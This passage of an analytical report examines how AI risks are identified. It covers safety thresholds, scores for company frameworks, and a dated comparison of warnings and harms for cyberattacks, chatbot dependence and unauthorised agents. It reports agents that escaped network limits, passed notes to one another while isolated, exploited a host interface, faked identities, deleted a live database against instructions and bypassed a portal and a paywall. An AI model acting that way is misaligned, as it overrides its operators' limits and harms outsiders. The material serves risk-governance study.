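*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the two states' definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. In California the damage must come from a single incident, so the state's law does not require a company to look for a harm that costs ten million people $200 each ($2 billion in total) if it happens in ten million separate conversations.

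California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

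### How 12 company frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for risk identification ranged from 7 per cent (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) to 32 per cent (OpenAI), with a median of 16 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent.

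None of the 12 companies committed to a process for finding risks not already on its list. All scored 0 or 10 per cent on this criterion, where 10 per cent means a bare mention. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company explained how it would look for them.

The companies did better at describing risks they already knew about. Meta wrote a scenario for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. One is a fully automated break-in at a large, well-protected company. For this scenario, Meta names an ability that a model would need and that testers can check for, such as solving complex hacking puzzles as well as a professional.

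Cohere's framework is a weak example. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, because Cohere considers research on them immature. Cohere at least gave a reason for its omissions, which most companies did not. But research on an emerging risk is nearly always immature, so a company that applied this rule consistently would leave out nearly every emerging risk.

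These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. For instance, OpenAI's open-ended testing of GPT-4o revealed that the model could imitate its users. Stelling and colleagues work or used to work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third overall. Other reviewers might well have given different marks for detail, but they would have found it harder to disagree about novel risks, because no framework described a process they could mark.

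### What changed after the summer of 2026

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its danger thresholds. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky an activity is. The company believes developers should have to produce documentation of this kind before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

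OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. After another model got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

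Most of these changes are controls on a risk that the July incident had already revealed, not a search for new kinds of risk. They are still valuable, particularly the earlier reviews. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review before public release would have come too late.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and can publish an explanation of how any redactions affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said they would have the same access as employees. All four organisations specialise in studying AI models, so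 they are more likely to discover that a model hides its intentions than to discover that children at a school have stopped learning to write.

### One risk from discovery to threshold

After someone identifies a risk, it has to go through several more stages before it affects a decision. Suppose a company learns that AI agents meant to work alone have been leaving one another messages. The second column of this table is invented, and most of the third comes from real companies.

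| Stage | What the company does | How the risk can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An engineer sees two agents leaving notes in a shared folder | An OpenAI team noticed such messages in May 2026, but leaders dealing with the resulting outage in July did not know |
| Risk register | The safety team adds "isolated agents communicate" and names an owner | OpenAI's and Meta's criteria for including a risk refer to harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable" |
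| Threat model | Analysts describe how agents could share out the work of attacking an outsider | None of the 12 companies clearly committed to using red-team findings in its threat models |
| Test | Testers run 500 agents at once and leave a shared folder unlocked | Testers who run one agent at a time will see nothing |
| Threshold | Training stops if agents communicate in more than 1 in 1,000 runs | Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category |
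| Decision | A committee enforces the threshold | Anthropic's 2025 policy let it consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without them |

Signatories of the EU Code must decide who is responsible for each part of risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. This gives signatories some protection against the first kind of loss, because a risk's owner should notice if it disappears from the agenda.

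Risks are perhaps most easily lost unnoticed when developers set or revise the thresholds that trigger safeguards. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said that AI help with sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, left the category out. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic still tests its models for this ability, but has no policy commitment that a result will trigger safeguards. xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds.

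Precise thresholds take a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that agents communicate in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the company in the table would need about 3,000 runs with no messages between agents. At 500 agents per run, that is 1.5 million agent sessions. A company with a release date to meet may prefer a vaguer threshold that uses a word such as "significant".

Thresholds also differ between companies. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, adjusted for who can use the model:

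expected extra harm = extra harm with public access × exposure factor

The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower if only approved users have access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model. If public access would add $2 billion of damage a year and approved access has a factor of 0.2 (both figures invented), restricting access to approved users would reduce the extra damage to $400 million a year. Anterola and colleagues worked through an example for cyberattacks using illustrative values they chose, but concluded that there was too little evidence to justify any number for biological risks.

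Signatories of the EU Code must set measurable danger levels for the four specified risks, though they can define these levels by a model's abilities instead of expected harm. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. This is reasonable for harms that are hard to measure, but it can also result in a weaker test for risks outside the specified four.

### Mandating methods or a whole process

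People disagree about how specific the law should be. Some want it to name methods, so that inspectors can check whether companies have used them. Words such as "appropriate" give inspectors little to check, and Stelling and colleagues found similar wording throughout the companies' frameworks. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that criticises the most demanding obligations for resting on developers' own declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

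Participants in RAND Europe's 2023 workshop wanted governments to mandate whole risk-management frameworks rather than single methods, because a company can turn any one method into a formality. If the law required only red teaming, a company could comply by testing the same four risks every year and filing a report. Legal requirements that name specific methods also go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI risk-management standards predate foundation models and assume a system with a narrow purpose.

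InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number, which makes it easy to write into a rule, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step.

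The EU Code is a compromise. It requires companies to follow a set process and consider four specified risks, but lets them choose how to gather outside information. The workshop's argument about methods seems right, since a useless scan can have the same name as a good one, but it doesn't settle how anyone would check the process. Regulators could instead require particular records: a dated risk register, the candidate risks the company rejected and why, and the people it consulted from outside AI. After an incident, an inspector could check whether the risk was on the register and, if the company had rejected it, whether its reason was good.

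Companies would probably respond by listing everything. A register with all 1,725 risks from MIT's database would protect a company from accusations of overlooking something, but it would not help the engineers. Inspectors would therefore also need to pick a few entries and ask for the tests that followed from them.

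## Three risks traced through the methods

Any comparison of methods has to count both the harms that a method missed and its warnings about harms that never happened. It also needs the dates of the warnings and harms, because a warning is much less useful if it comes after the damage.

Three different kinds of risk can illustrate how such a record works: AI-assisted cyberattacks, which people commit on purpose; emotional dependence on chatbots, which is chronic; and AI agents acting beyond their authorisation, where the system itself does something nobody asked for.

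### Two measures and a rule for matches

Recall and precision, which came up with the conservation scan of 2009, work for AI harms too. A method's recall is:

share of harms named in advance = harms the method named before they occurred ÷ all harms that occurred

Its precision is:

share of named risks that occurred = named risks that later caused harm ÷ all named risks

Suppose ten new kinds of AI harm occur within five years. In this invented example, three sources had published lists beforehand:

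| Source | Risks named | Later caused harm | Share of harms named in advance | Share of named risks that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of everything anyone has mentioned | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| A selective panel | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| One cautious expert | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |

A safety team would investigate 100 entries on the long list for each real harm it found, but only two on the panel's list. The cautious expert listed only real harms but missed nine out of ten. A nearly useless list can look perfect if it is judged only by the share of its entries that are real harms, or only by the share of real harms it includes.

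Both measures depend on what counts as a match. Under a strict but workable rule, a warning must predate the harm and state who or what acts, what they do and who is worse off. A test counts if researchers saw an AI system do what the warning described, or measured the effect on people. A harm counts if real people or organisations ended up worse off.

The rule excludes some respectable warnings. In August 2023, Shoker and colleagues wrote that foundation models could endanger state security through "accidents", which they defined as malfunctions of AI systems. That definition could cover an agent that breaks into a company or a chatbot that makes an arithmetic error. Their workshop was about measures to build trust between states, so they had little reason to be more specific, but the warning is too general to count as a prediction of either event.

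### AI-assisted cyberattack

On 19 and 20 February 2017, 36 people met in Oxford to discuss how "bad actors" might use AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that helped to organise the workshop, reports that the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The organisers asked these experts to consider risks such as automated hacking and targeted propaganda.

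The first day began with presentations that stressed underexplored risks. Participants then discussed scenarios in small groups, and afterwards possible defences. The next day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), after further research and comments from participants and outside experts. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

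They described eight ways in which AI might help digital attackers:

- writing personalised lures
- finding flaws in software
- hacking with less human help
- flooding a website with visitors that behave like people
- handling criminals' routine work, such as talking to ransomware victims
- choosing victims by wealth and willingness to pay
- corrupting AI models that other people rely on
- copying a company's model by sending it many questions

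Two of these come with short stories. In one, an AI system works out that the woman who manages a security robot likes model trains. She opens a brochure for a train set, and malware in it steals her password.

A test had already shown that part of this was possible. Seymour and Tully's *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* describes a program that chose promising targets on Twitter, picked a topic from each person's posts, wrote a message with a link and sent it at the hour when that person was usually active. In tests on 90 users, it succeeded between 30 and 66 per cent of the time, against 5 to 14 per cent for earlier mass phishing campaigns. McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016) dates the presentation to 4 August 2016 and notes that there was then no reason to think criminals were using anything similar. An even earlier program sent 41 emails to phishers and got two responses.

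Brundage and colleagues cite the Twitter test, so the workshop already had some evidence of the risk. The workshop added a wider view of which other parts of an attack could become cheaper with AI.

In 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they warned that such attacks could be hard to distinguish from human work. The earliest clear match here is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to scan thousands of network entry points, steal passwords and disguise malware as Microsoft tools. The agent also helped decide which data to steal and how much money to demand, with ransoms ranging from $75,000 to $500,000. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organisations, where Anthropic had written "potentially affecting". Under either wording, the stolen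 health and financial records that Anthropic describes are enough for a match.

A looser rule for what counts as a cyberattack would move the date back six years, to 2019. That year the insurer Euler Hermes reported that fraudsters had imitated a chief executive's voice, apparently with AI, and persuaded an employee to transfer about €220,000. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 of impersonation by synthetic speech, but these fraudsters deceived a person without breaking into a computer or account. Someone who wanted the 2018 report to look more accurate could easily call the fraud a cyberattack.

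### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Here the evidence of harm came before the structured warnings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs they must attend to, and this could damage their mental health. Laestadius and colleagues published one study of such harms in December 2022, using posts that users had written in an online forum from 2017 onwards.

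*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also cites two news stories, from 2023 and 2024, about people who had relationships with chatbots and died by suicide. A news story cannot establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death, so the Replika research is a better basis for the date, although it relies on users' own accounts.

The earliest clear warning from a structured exercise seems to be in NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, which drew on a public working group and mentions emotional attachment.

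The following month, OpenAI reported that some people in early tests of GPT-4o had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." This was a useful weak signal, but it does not count as a demonstration under the rule, because a person can say a fond goodbye to a chatbot and have no difficulty doing without it.

Fang and colleagues measured dependence directly. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They used a questionnaire to score, from 1 to 5, how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. After the first week, the average score was only 1.45.

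People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. Someone becoming attached to the chatbot might have talked to it more.

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause. For the same amount of time, people who used voice were less dependent than those who typed, though this difference faded with heavy use. People told to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. A team that looked for dependence only in intimate conversations could therefore have missed it.

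Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, but everyone had a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain the change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* deals with this problem by comparing people who talked to Replika with people who played word games. After three weeks, it found no significant average effect on participants' social lives. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships.

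Larger studies of ordinary use suggest that averages can hide problems concentrated among a few users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines the four-week experiment with an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported.

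These results are consistent with a risk that affects a minority of users, perhaps severely. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots make the typical person dependent, and four weeks is a short time to study something that may take years to develop.

### Agents acting beyond their authorisation

The people at the Oxford workshop could have named this risk too. They included Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, who all worked on AI safety, and the 2018 report cites a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Amodei, Chris Olah and others. But Brundage and colleagues limited their report to people who deliberately use AI to harm others, so it left out unintended harm.

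Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that three American agencies now define "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. This definition, from October 2026, is precise enough to use as a match rule.

In the British government's 2023 scenario work, experts came close to naming the risk when they listed evading human oversight among dangerous abilities, but the rule requires an event with a victim. RAND's 2025 Robot Insurgency exercise meets the rule because its uncontrolled agents attack other people's computers and vehicles, and people die.

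Testing had produced an example by then. In September 2024 OpenAI described how its o1 model had tried a hacking puzzle whose target had failed to start. Without being told to use the host computer, the model found an interface there that the testers had left open by mistake, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from that copy.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute saw AI agents take unauthorized actions that affected the outside world. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models in permissive tests. According to Eurasia Review, the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, so this was a near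 miss. The 8 per cent rate does not apply to ordinary products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

AI agents had begun causing harm outside tests by July 2025. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 public incidents, the earliest from that month, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Also that month, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes.

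Outsiders were affected by June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* reports that an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

Some later cases are harder to classify. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a fake tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. But its operators had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so it arguably did what they asked. Another Claude agent got past a paywall to obtain total vote counts in Georgia. It did so without being asked but did not alter any records, so this looks like a control incident with little or no harm.

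### The dates side by side

Each date in this table is a latest possible date. Somebody may find an earlier match, but the event had happened by then.

| Risk | Event | No later than | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | Test: a program writes and sends phishing messages | August 2016 | Seymour and Tully; McGill University |
| | Named: Oxford workshop | February 2017 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Brundage and colleagues |
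| | Harm: data theft and extortion | August 2025 | Anthropic |
| **Dependence** | Harm: Replika users' mental health | December 2022 | Laestadius and colleagues |
| | Named: profile for generative AI | July 2024 | NIST |
| | Test: four-week experiment | March 2025 | Fang and colleagues |
| **Unauthorised agents** | Test: a model uses the host computer | September 2024 | OpenAI |
| | Named: Robot Insurgency exercise | 2025 | RAND |
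| | Harm to users | July 2025 | IT Brew |
| | Harm to an outsider | June 2026 | Infosecurity Magazine |

RAND's exercise and the harm to users both date from 2025, so only the harm to outsiders clearly came after the warning.

### Why some methods were early and others late

Testing came first for cyberattacks and agents because a single success proves that a system can do something. Seymour and Tully needed a program and 90 targets, and OpenAI needed one unusual run. Dependence is a change in a person, so Fang and colleagues needed hundreds of people and four weeks to measure it.

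The Oxford workshop identified the risk of cyberattacks early, partly because criminals' motives haven't changed. Participants knew that people steal data for money, so they could go through the steps of a familiar crime and ask which ones AI would make easier. There is no familiar crime to start from with dependence, because the user is content and the company has done nothing illegal. The workshop did not cover unauthorised agents because the organisers' question excluded them, although several participants understood the problem.

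**Scanning** might have found dependence years earlier, because Replika's users were describing their attachment on a public forum from 2017. But people who scan for AI risks tend to read research papers and technology news instead of such forums. The British **scenarios** did not cover AI companions until 2026, more than three years after the Replika study.

**Expert elicitation** was late mainly because organisers used it to estimate the size of risks that were already on a list. SaferAI's cyber estimates came out four months after Anthropic's report. The first studies of dependence were already public when MIT's panel ranked overreliance 20th of 24 for severity in late 2025. Experts can also predict a risk too early. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey at a security conference in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Some attackers may have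 done so in secret, but the earliest clear harm in the table came about eight years later.

**Incident analysis** can only begin after the first harm, so its speed matters. In the ledger of 59 incidents, the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. In the Australian case, 84 days passed before anyone notified the agency responsible. Such delays are long for a break-in but short compared with the delay for dependence, where the Replika study appeared about five years after the earliest posts it examined.

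Such delays can also mislead a scorer. A workshop that warned in August 2026 about agents getting into government portals would have looked prophetic in September, when the Australian case came to light, even though the agent had opened the files in June. Scorers should therefore compare the date of the warning with the date of the event, not the date of the headline.

### Scoring the 2018 list

The eight digital scenarios of 2018 are specific enough to check against at least one case, the extortion that Anthropic described, and two of them clearly match it. The criminal's agent hacked with little human help and tried new disguises when the first ones failed. It also handled routine criminal work by writing ransom notes with deadlines and penalties.

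A third match is arguable. Brundage and colleagues imagined criminals using data to choose rich victims, whereas this criminal used stolen accounts to set the ransom after the break-in. The other five do not match. For example, the agent searched for systems with weaknesses, but Anthropic does not describe it discovering new flaws.

| Rule | Scenarios that match this case | Share of named risks that occurred |
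|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Generous | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Strict, and within the report's five-year horizon | 0 of 8 | 0% |

Scoring the same list against the same crime therefore gives three quite different results. None is a fair score for the whole report, because one case cannot represent every attack since 2018. Brundage and colleagues also described their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and said that some were already happening on a small scale.

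The details are more informative than the score. In another of the report's stories, criminals infect hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. In the 2025 case, one criminal demanded much larger sums from a small number of organisations. The warning was right about the kind of crime, but defenders who followed it would have prepared for a different version.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

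Once people know what happened, old warnings can seem more accurate than they were, especially vague ones. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, later described how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. This was not a prediction of dependence half a century early, because he was describing people he had already observed, and emotional involvement is not the same as dependence.

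Vague warnings are common in published lists. Slattery and colleagues sorted their 1,725 entries by kind of harm but could not place 219, which lacked the necessary detail or did not describe a risk. Their example of a description too broad to classify is "damage to political and economic institutions", which almost any decade of political or economic trouble would confirm.

Poor incident reports cause the opposite problem. Only 24 per cent of the 59 incidents in the ledger included a full account of the root cause. For the rest, a scorer may not be able to tell whether an agent ignored its limits or its operator never set any. The scorer then can't judge whether a warning about disobedient agents came true.

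The three cases illustrate how to compare the methods, but they do not prove that any method is better than another. All three risks were chosen because they had already caused harm, so the share of named risks that occurred would be 100 per cent by construction. Structured exercises named two of the three in advance, if one counts harm to outsiders in the case of the agents. Even if the three had been a random sample of harmful risks, that result would be compatible with exercises naming anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent of such risks in advance.

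A proper test would use two independent samples. Researchers would draw harms at random from incident records to see how many had been named in advance, and draw warnings at random from old scans, workshops and scenarios to see how many came true. Before scoring, they would set the deadline and the rule for what counts as a match. Two scorers who did not know which method had produced the warning would then judge each pair of warning and event. The sample of harms would also need sources besides news databases, or it would include very few cases of dependence.
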